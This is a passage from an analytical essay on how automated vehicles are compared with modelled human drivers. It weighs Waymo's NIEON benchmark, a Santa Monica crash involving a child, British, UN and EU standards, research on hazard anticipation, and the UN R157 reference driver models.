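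That defence is sound for an engineering study of reactions, but weaker when NIEON also has to represent how a reasonable person drives. Kusano and colleagues, describing Waymo's release test, call NIEON a sufficient benchmark for collision avoidance partly because it represents "the definition of reasonable human behavior when driving". They take this to mean being attentive and unimpaired, but an attentive, unimpaired driver can still drive past a school too fast.

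The same difficulty affects which crashes count as preventable. Kusano and colleagues treat NIEON as a standard of "reasonable preventability", but whether NIEON can avoid a crash depends partly on how the software under test drove into the scenario. The release that braked earlier for pedestrians, for example, also changed NIEON's timing. A crash can therefore be unpreventable for NIEON because the automated car arrived too fast, when a slower approach could have made it easy for both NIEON and the software to avoid.

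Waymo first released the Chandler paper in 2022, and SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, published it on 7 April 2026. The results in the published abstract are the same as in 2022, so they describe software that is at least four years old, although Scanlon and colleagues call the system "currently deployed". According to the NTSB, the car in Santa Monica was a Jaguar running Waymo's fifth-generation system. The Chandler simulations used a Chrysler minivan.

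The published abstract also omits a sentence that appeared in the 2022 version and in the abstract by Scanlon and colleagues that SAE listed ahead of publication. The sentence explained that NIEON evaluates only collision avoidance, because it inherits the behaviour of the system under test before the conflict. The published abstract still says that the study examined collision avoidance, but not that the simulated human starts at the automated car's speed.

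This may be routine shortening. The abstract of the companion paper on the release test, by Kusano and colleagues, also lost a caveat between the 2022 version and the one SAE listed for 2026. The missing caveat was that the test is one of many methods Waymo uses to judge readiness. The 2026 abstract still gives NIEON as the basis of the pass mark.

### The Santa Monica figures at other speeds

If Waymo used NIEON in the usual way, the "same situation" in which its modeled attentive driver hit the girl at 14 mph included the car's approach speed of 17 mph. The braking formula gives a rough estimate of what would have happened if the same driver had approached at a different speed.

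This calculation is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the crash. It assumes that Waymo's rounded figures are right, that the human brakes at NIEON's maximum of 8.3 m/s² without swerving, that the girl is the same distance away when she comes into view, and that braking reaches full strength at once. In NIEON, braking builds up gradually, which has nearly the same effect as adding 0.14 seconds to the response time. Waymo hasn't published the response time it used, so the calculation covers a range from 0.5 to 1.2 seconds.

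Slowing from 17 to 14 mph at 8.3 m/s² takes 1.1 metres. A driver with a response time of 0.5 seconds covers another 3.8 metres before the brakes act, so the girl must have been about 4.9 metres from the point of contact when the response time began. From that distance, the same driver could stop in time from 13.0 mph. If the response time was 1.2 seconds, the distance must have been about 10.2 metres, and the driver could stop in time from 14.4 mph.

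The uncertainty about response time therefore makes little difference to the result. Waymo's own figure of 14 mph for the impact speed determines how much room the human had, and a longer response time implies that the girl was further away. Across the whole range of response times, the attentive human who hits the girl at 14 mph would have stopped before reaching her if they had approached about 2.5 to 4 mph more slowly.

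The table shows the results at several approach speeds for a human who responds in 0.8 seconds and for a car that brakes just as hard but starts a quarter of a second sooner. That earlier start would account for Waymo's 6 mph.

| Approach speed | Attentive human | Car that responds 0.25 s sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | Hits at about 20 mph | Hits at about 14 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits at 14 mph | Hits at 6 mph |
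| 15 mph | Hits at about 8.5 mph | Stops in time |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

If the automated car had been travelling at 20 mph, it would have hit the girl at 14 mph, as hard as the simulated human did in Waymo's comparison. A simulated human travelling at 20 mph would have hit her at 20 mph, so the comparison would still have favoured the car, and the difference in crash energy would have been larger than the one Waymo reported. Waymo could have described that much worse collision, too, as a demonstration of its system's safety benefit.

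The row for 15 mph is relevant because that was the limit in the school zone the car had just left. Keeping to that limit for another couple of seconds would have cut the simulated human's impact speed from 14 mph to between 6.5 and 10 mph, depending on the response time. The quicker car would have stopped before impact. On these assumptions, it would also have stopped from about 16 mph, though a difference of 1 mph is no larger than the rounding in Waymo's figures.

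Holding the distance fixed is a simplification. If the girl had run out at the same moment, a slower car would have been further back. She also seems to have almost cleared the car's path, so a car arriving slightly later might have missed her without stopping. But a car arriving at a different moment could have met another child, or the girl might have judged the gap differently. The formula leaves out these possibilities, but it shows how strongly the result depends on a speed that Waymo's comparison takes as given.

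The calculation supports part of Koopman's objection to calling such crashes unavoidable. Neither driver in Waymo's comparison could have stopped from 17 mph in the distance available, but both could have stopped from 13 mph. The calculation doesn't show that a careful driver would have been driving at 13 mph on 24th Street. That depends on how people drive past queues of cars near schools.

### Fewer conflicts and a worse score

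The handover leaves out how a car came to be in trouble on one occasion. Reaction tests also leave out how often it gets into trouble. If every collision begins with a conflict, the chance of a collision over a given stretch of driving is:

P(collision) = P(conflict) × P(collision given conflict)

A reaction test measures only how often a conflict ends in a crash. Suppose two systems drive the same distance. System A gets into 100 conflicts and crashes in 10% of them, while system B gets into 20 and crashes in 25%. System A has better reactions by this measure, since it avoids a crash in 90% of its conflicts compared with 75% for system B, but it crashes ten times while system B crashes five times.

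Such a reversal is plausible because anticipation, such as slowing early, prevents the conflicts that a little extra time or distance can avoid, and those are often the easiest to escape once they arise. The remaining conflicts are harder on average, so a system that becomes more careful can get a worse reaction score even if its reactions haven't changed.

In the Chandler results, Waymo's system got into 16 conflicts and crashed in four of them, a rate of 25%. If a less careful version had failed to slow early in the other 20 avoidable cases but escaped every one by braking hard, it would have had 36 conflicts and the same four crashes, a rate of 11%. It would have looked more than twice as good on this measure without preventing any more collisions. Its passengers would also have gone through 20 more emergency stops, each with some risk of a collision from behind.

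A fixed set of scenarios, such as Waymo's release test, avoids part of this problem because the easy conflicts stay in the set when the software improves. But it can't show how often a system would encounter each scenario on the road.

Safety analysts have long included both terms in their estimates. Smith, Bellone and colleagues (2015), in *Benefits Estimation Framework for Automated Vehicle Operations*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, use a formula from 2000 to calculate the share of crashes that a new system would prevent:

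system effectiveness = 1 − (exposure ratio × crash prevention ratio)

The exposure ratio compares how often vehicles get into conflicts with and without the system. The crash prevention ratio compares how likely a conflict is to end in a crash, so despite its name, a lower value is better. In the example above, replacing system B with system A gives an exposure ratio of 100/20, or 5, and a crash prevention ratio of 10%/25%, or 0.4. The effectiveness is 1 − 5 × 0.4 = −1, which means 100% more crashes.

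Computer simulations can supply the crash prevention ratio, but the exposure ratio usually comes from trials on real roads, which are often too short to measure it well. Smith and colleagues note that analysts therefore sometimes set it to one, which assumes that the new system doesn't change how often conflicts occur. They call this assumption conservative, which is true when the new system reduces conflicts. For the switch from B to A, however, setting the ratio to one would make a doubling of crashes look like a 60% reduction.

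The assumption is easier to defend for a device such as automatic emergency braking, because a human still controls the approach to the hazard. A fully automated system sets its own speed, gaps and route, so it partly determines how many conflicts occur.

Counting conflicts also requires defining them, and the definition can change the score. Smith and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a conflict might begin when two vehicles are less than six seconds from colliding and become an imminent crash at 2.5 seconds. The Chandler study instead classified cases by how hard Waymo's car braked or turned. Slowing at 0.45 g counted as conflict avoidance, and slowing at 0.55 g counted as a conflict. A system that brakes sharply for minor hazards would therefore record many conflicts, most of which would not end in a crash.

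Approach speed affects the number of conflicts as well as their outcome. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) counts an encounter between a pedestrian and a vehicle as a conflict if the estimated time to collision falls below two seconds. For automated vehicles, 18–30% of encounters became conflicts when both parties were moving slower than 1.5 m/s (about 3 mph), compared with 77% when both were moving faster than 3.5 m/s (about 8 mph). Part of this increase comes from the measure itself, because at a given distance a faster vehicle has less time to collision. The speeds were also well below those on 24th Street.

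Human-driven vehicles had more conflicts than automated ones at the same speeds, reaching 85% in the fastest group. This comparison includes whether a conflict arises at all, as well as reactions. But it matches the vehicles by their speed at the start of the encounter, so it leaves out the benefit of a driver who would have arrived more slowly.

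## What careful drivers do before a hazard appears

In his objection, Koopman assumes that a careful human would have slowed before the girl ran into 24th Street. This could be a claim about how people ought to drive or about how they actually do. Legal texts only partly settle how people ought to drive, because they differ in how much they require before a danger is visible. Research on real drivers suggests that experienced drivers look for hidden dangers more often than beginners, but that many drivers slow down too little or not at all.

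### The careful and competent driver in British law

British law already holds human drivers to this standard. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, as amended, a person drives carelessly when their driving falls below "what would be expected of a competent and careful driver". A court considers the circumstances the driver could be expected to know about, which may include a school or a parked van as well as a pedestrian already in the road.

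Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies nearly the same phrase to automated vehicles. The transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles, with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make British roads safer overall. The section doesn't define such a driver or mention hazards that nobody can yet see. The official text lists the section as not yet in force, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement before ministers can authorise any vehicles.

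The draft statement, published on 17 June in the Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), is more specific and proposes ten principles. Under Principle 3, self-driving vehicles should "predict, detect, and respond to hazards proactively", which includes "predicting and detecting potential or existing hazards" and taking timely action that suits the context. A child who may be standing behind a parked van is a potential hazard, so the principle covers latent hazards as well as visible ones. Under Principle 4, vehicles should adapt to the road and the weather and "maintain safe margins".

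Neither principle gives a speed or a distance. The most concrete instructions come from Principle 1, which says vehicles should follow the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to using the road. The Code's advice is to drive slowly near schools and when passing parked vehicles, especially ice cream vans, because children may run into the road. Drivers who follow this advice slow down because of where they are, before they see a child.

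The Department for Transport defined careful driving by behaviour after asking the public and industry what the phrase meant. Respondents to a 2025 call for evidence mentioned anticipating hazards and acting to avoid them. People at six public workshops gave similar answers, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam as a benchmark. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because too few automated vehicles drive on British roads to provide the data and crash figures become available only after a vehicle has been authorised.

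Someone still has to set the standard for how well the vehicle must behave. Two British agencies, one of which runs the driving test, have adapted driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles. According to the department, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact definition for automated lane keeping, in which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to be admitted to driving examiner training. Many motorists who have never had a crash would probably not meet that standard.

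Parts of the British draft also fit a less demanding standard. Under Principle 10, any human data used for comparison should represent drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Such a driver might still pass a row of parked cars at the speed limit. If "traffic rules" includes the Highway Code's advice to slow down, Principle 10 comes closer to Principle 3, but this is unclear from the draft.

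The consultation also mentions an operator that compares its system with an "ideal human driver" who doesn't get distracted or tired. The Department for Transport suggests that this driver "may resemble a 'careful and competent' driver, under some definitions". The printed version links the remark to Waymo's article about NIEON. NIEON fits that description if careful driving means paying attention and reacting promptly, but not under Principle 3, because it can't predict a potential hazard or slow down for one.

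### The UN rules and an older European text

The UN's draft rules for automated driving, as quoted in the British consultation, require an automated system's safety to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The draft presents this "as a general concept". Like section 2 of the British Act, the quoted sentence sets a level of safety without specifying what the driver does before a hazard appears.

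These rules are not yet in force. The UN's forum for vehicle standards approved them on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that they would take effect in roughly one month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, which gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends in late January 2027.

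A separate guidance document will explain how manufacturers can show that they meet the standard. Under one draft amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a manufacturer could compare its system with a reference driver, show that the system behaves as a competent and careful driver would, or do both. The guidance would not rank one approach above the other. The manufacturer would have to explain how it defined the driver and allowed for differences between countries. Britain proposed similar wording on 31 May, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

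This flexibility lets the manufacturer write much of the definition, subject to the approval authority's judgement. A company could offer NIEON as its reference driver, and the authority would have to notice that NIEON covers only collision avoidance and ask for other evidence about the approach to a hazard. The guidance may also arrive after the regulation takes effect, which could happen about two months before the forum's vote on the guidance, scheduled for March 2027 in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

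The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles are more explicit about precaution. The European Commission (2022) required these vehicles to show "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users and "risk minimising behaviour when critical situations could become imminent". Its examples include "obstructed" pedestrians and cyclists, meaning those hidden from the vehicle. Of the texts discussed here, this comes closest to directly requiring a vehicle to drive differently because of someone it can't yet detect.

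In the matching test, a hidden pedestrian crosses in front of the vehicle, which must cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car that arrives at 50 km/h and hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h meets this requirement. With the same braking, a car that had already slowed to 30 km/h would have stopped in a little over half the distance the first car needed to slow from 50 to 30 km/h, but the test doesn't require the slower approach. Approval authorities may test any of the performance requirements, so they could examine anticipation separately, but the regulation sets a numerical requirement only for the braking. These provisions come from the original 2022 text, and a later regulation on EUR-Lex amends the annex that contains the test.

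### The argument from negligence

Koopman bases his version of the standard on negligence, the part of civil law that deals with harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A court asks whether someone could have foreseen harm of this kind, what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, and whether doing so would have prevented the harm. These questions cover the whole drive, so a driver who brakes perfectly can still be negligent for having approached too fast.

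Koopman argues that the same reasoning should apply when a computer drives. In his book *Embodied AI Safety*, he writes that models of conflict response can't by themselves show that a system avoids negligent driving, because they leave out failures to respond to a high-risk setting. He also thinks companies must show that their systems are better than a human driver crash by crash, because overall statistics won't win public acceptance.

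This argument is about what drivers owe other people, so evidence that most don't slow near schools wouldn't refute it. The law doesn't lower its standard for drivers who fall short of it. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced one, although the learner could not have met it. But what drivers usually do is still evidence of what is reasonable. If nearly every careful parent on 24th Street drives past the queue at 17 mph, a court would hesitate to call that speed negligent.

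A crash in Santa Monica falls under California law, which has a rule comparable to the British and UN standards. The state's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" for the visibility, the traffic and the road, whatever the posted limit. Driving 17 mph in a 25-mph zone can therefore be illegal if that is too fast for the conditions.

To decide whether more care would have prevented the harm, a court would ask what would have happened if the Waymo car, with its own sensors and brakes, had approached more slowly. This is also a different comparison from Waymo's. On the rough calculation in the previous section, the car would have stopped in time from about 16 mph, and the attentive human from about 13 mph. The car would have needed to slow down less to avoid her because its reactions were better.

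### Looking for dangers that are still hidden

Licensing authorities have gathered some evidence on whether people anticipate hidden dangers. Britain added a hazard-perception test to its driving exam in 2002. Learners watch clips filmed from a driver's seat and click when they see a hazard developing, scoring more for earlier clicks. In *Cohort II*, Wells, Tong and colleagues (2008) surveyed people who had qualified before and after the change. In their first year of driving, those who had taken the new test reported about 11% fewer crashes of the kind it might prevent. These were crashes on public roads, above manoeuvring speed, for which the driver accepted some blame.

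Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, followed drivers who had taken the test used in Queensland, Australia. Over the next year, those who had failed were 25% more likely to crash while driving. This figure excludes crashes while parking or reversing and is adjusted for age, sex and the amount of driving. The margin of error was wide, from 6% to 48%.

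Both effects are modest, and the British one could partly reflect other changes over the same years. Like reaction tests for automated vehicles, the British test awards points only once a hazard has begun to develop. A click also doesn't show whether the person would have slowed down. The results support the idea that noticing danger early helps drivers avoid crashes, but they provide little evidence about precaution.

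Eye-tracking is better suited to studying latent hazards because it can record where drivers look before anything has happened. In *Using eye movements to evaluate effects of driver age on risk perception in a driving simulator*, Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues (2005) had 72 participants drive through scenes that might hide a hazard, such as a truck parked just before a pedestrian crossing. The researchers noted whether each driver looked towards where a pedestrian could emerge, or otherwise showed by their gaze that they had recognised the risk.

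Drivers aged 16 and 17 showed signs of recognising the risk in about 35% of cases, those aged 19 to 29 in 50%, and those aged 60 to 75 in 66%. This agrees with Koopman's remark that older drivers have better safety records despite slower reflexes. Even the oldest group gave no sign of recognising the risk about a third of the time, so a reference driver who always checks the edge of a parked truck would be more careful than the typical experienced driver in this study.

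Training can improve this kind of looking. In *Can younger drivers be trained to scan for information that will reduce their risk in roadway traffic scenarios that are hard to identify as hazardous?*, Pradhan, Pollatsek and colleagues (2009) gave some young drivers a short computer course on where hidden dangers tend to be. They then tracked the eyes of trained and untrained drivers on real roads. Trained drivers looked at the relevant areas 64% of the time, and untrained drivers 37%. The improvement extended to situations quite unlike those in the course.

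The course didn't clearly reduce crashes. Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016) tested a version of it on a much larger scale in *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training Program for Novice Teen Drivers*. They recruited 5,251 Californians aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their driving test, trained some of them, and compared the groups' crash records over the following year. The course had no significant effect overall. Trained young men had about 24% fewer crashes than untrained ones. Trained young women had about 11% more, but that increase could easily be due to chance. Because the benefit appeared in only one sex, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. One possible reason for the weak result is that drivers can look in the right place without slowing down.

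### From looking to slowing

Some experiments have measured speed as well as attention. McKenna, Horswill and Alexander (2006), in *Does anticipation training affect drivers' risk taking?*, used video simulations to measure how fast people would choose to drive. New drivers who had practised anticipating hazards took fewer risks afterwards. The training didn't make them more cautious everywhere, so it seemed to work by helping them recognise hazardous scenes. Such selective caution is desirable because slowing down on every road would make journeys longer without much benefit.

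In *Commentary training improves responsiveness to hazards in a driving simulator* (2010), Crundall, Andrews and colleagues taught learners to describe possible hazards aloud as they drove, a technique long used in police driver training. On a simulated route with nine hazards, the trained learners slowed sooner on the approach, braked sooner and crashed less often than untrained learners. Their advantage therefore began before the point where a reaction test normally starts timing.

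Drivers without special training adjust their speed too, at least a little. Marshall, Garrick and Hansen (2008), in *Reassessing On-Street Parking*, analysed more than 250 stretches of road and found that people drove significantly more slowly where cars parked along the street. They may have been thinking about hidden pedestrians, but parked cars also make a street feel narrower, and drivers may slow down to protect their mirrors.

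Drivers who slow down as a precaution may not slow down enough. In *The effects of on-street parking and road environment visual complexity on travel speed and reaction time*, Edquist, Rudin-Brown and Lenné (2012) tested 29 people in a driving simulator. When the parking bays were full, participants drove more slowly, moved away from the parked cars towards the centre of the road, and found driving more demanding. These adjustments did not make up for the extra difficulty when a pedestrian appeared unexpectedly, and the researchers concluded that drivers had not slowed enough to keep their response times safe.

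Many drivers don't even slow to the posted limit near schools. *Child Pedestrians at Risk* (2000), a roadside survey by the American charity National SAFE KIDS Campaign, found that nearly two-thirds of drivers in school zones were speeding in the half-hour before or after school. The survey is old, its publisher campaigns on the issue, and speeding rates vary with signs, enforcement and road width. It is still strong evidence against assuming that the typical driver takes special care at drop-off time.

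Visible children seem to have some effect on how fast people drive. Kattan, Tay and Acharjee (2011), in *Managing speed at school and playground zones*, measured speeds in Calgary, Canada, where the limit in these zones was 30 km/h. Drivers went more slowly and obeyed the limit more often when children were present. They also did so on two-lane roads and where there were fences. But a driver who slows partly because children are visible on the pavement might not slow for a child hidden behind an SUV.

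These studies show that anticipation is a skill that improves with experience and training, and that it can lower a driver's speed before an emergency. They also show that ordinary drivers use it unevenly. None of them measured how people drive past a queue of cars outside a school, so we can't use them to determine how fast a careful driver would have gone on 24th Street. The evidence is much stronger that a careful person should have slowed down than that most people would have.

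### Different drivers, different verdicts

People who compare an automated car with "a human" may mean different kinds of driver. Britain's Law Commissions, which advise the government on law reform, considered three possible standards for automated vehicles before the 2024 Act: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and the average driver. According to the Department for Transport, everyone the Commissions consulted agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that.

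The average driver represents everybody on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Comparisons of crash rates between an automated fleet and human traffic usually use this driver or something close to it. Waymo's 14 mph figure is for an always-attentive driver who approaches the girl at the same speed as the Waymo car. Koopman and the British principles use a careful driver, who is attentive and also adapts to latent hazards. The department considers this a higher standard than the average driver, partly because some people have the skill to drive well and don't always use it.

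The choice affects the verdict on the Santa Monica crash. The table extends the previous section's rough calculation, again using a 0.8-second response time, and compares each result with the Waymo car's reported impact speed of just under 6 mph.

| Human used for comparison | Approach speed | Result for the human | The Waymo car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, driving at the limit | 25 mph | Hits at 25 mph | Much better |
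| Attentive, with the car's own approach | 17 mph | Hits at 14 mph | Better |
| Careful, slows slightly | 15 mph | Hits at about 8.5 mph | Slightly better |
| Careful, slows more | 13 mph | Stops in time | Worse |

The driver in the top row isn't unusually bad, since many people drive at or above the limit near schools. At 25 mph, this driver would cover almost 9 metres before the brakes acted but had only about 7, and so would hit the girl without slowing. A distracted driver going 17 mph might do the same. The car did well compared with either driver, and Waymo's supporters are right to point this out.

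The two careful drivers are harder to judge, because a difference of 2 mph between them reverses the result. Anyone who says that a careful human would have avoided the girl needs to give a speed and a reason for it. Neither Koopman nor the legal texts do this, and the research on drivers is too general to supply a speed.

*Better Than Whom?* (2026), from the newsletter Changing Lanes, raises a similar concern and compares these standards using the Santa Monica crash. The newsletter favours automated driving but is quite sympathetic to Koopman's view. It calls his standard "Professional" because society already expects more care from bus and taxi drivers than from other motorists. This standard is stricter than British law, which expects every driver to be careful and competent. The Dutch definition, based on trainee examiners, comes close to the Professional standard.

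Changing Lanes objects that professional drivers have no agreed rule for how cautious to be in each place. Two good bus drivers may pass the same parked cars at different speeds, and nobody thinks either has done wrong unless there is a crash. If people define reasonable care only after a crash, they can always argue that the car should have gone more slowly, and no automated system could ever be cleared. Judging each crash separately, as Koopman proposes, makes this worse in one respect, because it examines only cases where precaution failed or was missing.

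According to the newsletter, this objection doesn't excuse Waymo in Santa Monica, because the school, the hour, the double-parked vehicles and the crossing guard were all recognisable signs of danger beforehand. The double parking and the guard appear only in NHTSA's account, but both agencies agree on the school, the drop-off hour and a tall vehicle that blocked the view. Those facts are enough to make a child in the road foreseeable, though people could still disagree about the right speed.

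Another objection is that holding automated cars to a higher standard could keep them off the road for longer, and some of the people driving in the meantime will be drunk or exhausted. The British government gives a similar reason for not demanding more than careful and competent driving. Changing Lanes calls this the hardest objection to dismiss, but replies that the same argument would justify any system slightly safer than the average driver, however badly that system behaved around children.

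As a compromise, it proposes setting firm rules in advance for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones during operating hours, construction sites and the streets around a stadium before a match. Elsewhere, companies would disclose what the car perceived and how it responded, and regulators would state beforehand that a bad outcome doesn't prove fault. This would answer much of the complaint about hindsight, because engineers can build a known rule into the software and testers can check it without waiting for a crash.

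Fixed boundaries would still leave some cases to judgement. In Santa Monica, the queue of cars that hid the girl continued beyond the end of the 15-mph zone. The posted limits would have allowed a driver to speed up where the zone ended, but a careful driver would have had good reason to wait until they had passed the queue.

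## Driver models that act before a conflict

NIEON's response time starts when another road user does something the driver didn't expect. Several other driver models act earlier. They may brake lightly for a car that is drifting towards their lane, keep enough distance in case the car ahead brakes hard, or seek a better view round an obstruction. Under the draft UN guidance, a manufacturer could propose any of them as its reference driver. But most of these models only respond sooner to road users they can already see, and few would slow down for a child who might be behind an SUV.

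### Rules for cut-ins on the motorway

UN Regulation No. 157 contains the best-documented examples. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on motorways and similar roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The original version applied at speeds up to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records an amendment adopted in June 2022 that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

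The original text of the regulation, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, includes rules for avoiding conflicts. A car travelling at 60 km/h must stay at least 26.7 metres, or 1.6 seconds, behind the vehicle ahead. In situations without a specific rule, the system must minimise risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver could".

There is a specific rule for cut-ins, in which a slower car moves into the automated car's lane a short distance ahead. A presentation published by SIP-adus, a Japanese research programme on automated driving, gives it as a formula. When the other car is 30 cm inside the lane, the automated car must avoid a collision if

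TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

TTC (time to collision) is the number of seconds until the cars touch if neither changes speed, and v is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula describes a driver who waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². This driver needs 0.35v + v²/12 metres to slow to the other car's speed, and dividing by v turns that distance into a time. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

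Suppose the automated car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the other at 20 m/s. The closing speed is 5 m/s, so the threshold is 0.77 seconds, or just under 4 metres. If the other car moves in closer than that, the regulation doesn't require the automated car to avoid it.

### The careful-driver model

The regulation provides two reference driver models as a more general standard. Both can brake but not steer, and both classify cut-ins and similar events as either preventable by a competent and careful driver or unpreventable. Under the regulation, an automated system should avoid the preventable events.

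The **careful-driver model** came from Japan. Its developers took settings from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023). The model tracks how far the car in the next lane is from the centre of its lane. Cars normally wander a little, so the model does not respond to movements of up to 0.375 metres to either side. Once the car goes further, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, but it brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds.

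In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), the simulated driver first lifts off the accelerator, which slows the car slightly, and then brakes increasingly hard, up to about 7.6 m/s², which is close to NIEON's maximum. In the example with a closing speed of 5 m/s, the model does nothing until the other car is within 10 metres because of the two-second limit.

The fixed delay is a weakness when the other car moves across quickly, because the model then responds later relative to the danger. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide touches the line after moving 0.85 metres from the centre. If it moves sideways at 0.5 m/s, it is about 10 cm over the line when the model's 1.15-second delay ends. At 1 m/s, it is nearly 70 cm over.

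### The fuzzy safety model

The regulation's other reference driver, the **fuzzy safety model**, starts by predicting whether the two cars' paths will cross. It checks whether the other car is ahead, slower and moving sideways towards the model's lane, and whether it would get there before the model's car had passed. If any of these conditions fails, the model does nothing. If they all hold, it compares the gap between the cars with two distances:

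safe distance = v₂τ + v₂²/(2 × 4) − v₁²/(2 × 7) + 2

unsafe distance = v₂τ + v₂²/(2 × 6) − v₁²/(2 × 7)

Here v₂ is the speed of the model's car, v₁ the speed of the other car and τ a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. Each formula subtracts the distance the other car would cover in an emergency stop from the distance the model's car travels before and during braking. The safe distance allows the model's car to stop with comfortable braking at 4 m/s², while the unsafe distance requires 6 m/s². *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives these settings, along with a 2-metre margin that the model adds when it compares the gap with the two distances.

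"Fuzzy" means the model treats danger as a matter of degree. The danger score is 0 when the gap is larger than the safe distance and 1 when it is smaller than the unsafe distance. Between those distances, the score and the braking both rise linearly as the gap shrinks, with braking going from 0 to 4 m/s². Another score, for imminent collisions, can raise the braking to 6 m/s².

In the example, the fuzzy model starts to respond when the gap drops to about 72 metres and requests its full comfortable braking at about 44 metres. The careful-driver model does not respond until the gap is 10 metres. At 72 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, a collision is more than 14 seconds away, so the fuzzy model acts well before a conflict.

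That long horizon also makes the model sensitive to harmless movements. The faster car would take about 16 seconds to pass the slower one completely, and in that time a sideways drift of only 10 cm per second would make ordinary-sized cars collide. Drivers often drift that fast within their own lane without intending to leave it.

In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas and colleagues (2022) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared the fuzzy model with the models then in the regulation and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules. They point out that the regulation's models either do nothing or brake fully. By anticipating, the fuzzy model avoids some collisions that those models would classify as unpreventable. Whether a collision after a cut-in counts as a failure by the automated system can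 therefore depend on which reference driver is used.

### How real drivers responded to the same cut-ins

Mattas and colleagues used recordings of everyday motorway traffic, which contain few emergencies. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested the two reference drivers on near-crashes. They selected 38 cut-ins from SHRP2, the American recordings on which Waymo's researchers based their timing model. In each cut-in, an attentive driver had braked to avoid a collision. They removed the driver's braking and kept the car at its previous speed until the model being tested braked.

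| Result in the 38 near-crashes | Human drivers | Careful-driver model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which the driver or model braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Typical start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The three collisions are more serious than they look, because only 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision if nobody had braked. The careful-driver model failed to prevent one in eight of those. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly, and a fixed delay does the most harm in that situation.

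Olleja and colleagues think the human drivers were probably average or slightly worse. Two-thirds were under 35, and the sample, like Waymo's, probably left out drivers who had slowed early. A model of a careful driver should therefore respond earlier than they did, but the regulation's model usually responded later. An automated system could match this benchmark and still have collisions that ordinary drivers avoid.

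The evidence against the fuzzy model is less clear. Olleja and colleagues call it overly careful, but braking earlier than a young American driver is not in itself a fault. They also compared when braking began rather than how hard it was, and the fuzzy model is designed to brake gently at first. Its reactions to harmless movements are more concerning. In one near-crash, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. In the everyday traffic that Mattas and colleagues studied, it often responded to cars that never crossed the lane line.

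A benchmark model that acts before a conflict can also be too strict for the wrong reason. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that wobbles slightly in its lane, straightens, and cuts in sharply a second or two later. The fuzzy model may avoid the collision only because it had already braked for the wobble. The crash would then count as preventable, although a careful human might have ignored the wobble and had no time to react to the cut-in.

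Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency to both models, such as the other car's sideways speed. This would help with timing, but neither model would set the approach speed. In the near-crash simulations, both started at the human driver's speed, just as NIEON starts at the automated car's speed. In approval tests, the scenario sets the starting speeds and gaps.

Motorways also have latent hazards. The regulation covers one in its cut-out scenario, where the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a slow or stationary car. A driver who follows at a longer distance has a better chance of stopping in time, but here too the scenario sets that distance.

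Wang and colleagues interpret "careful" as timely awareness of risk and "competent" as skill in critical situations. By these definitions, the careful-driver model is mainly a model of competence, and the evidence from near-crashes casts doubt on its competence too. The fuzzy model includes some care, but only towards cars in view.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and hidden road users

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, extends the idea of a safe distance to road users the car can't see. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is a set of rules for automated cars, not a model of human driving, but researchers such as Mattas and colleagues also use it as a reference driver.

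For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v₂ρ + ½aρ² + (v₂ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₁²/(2B)

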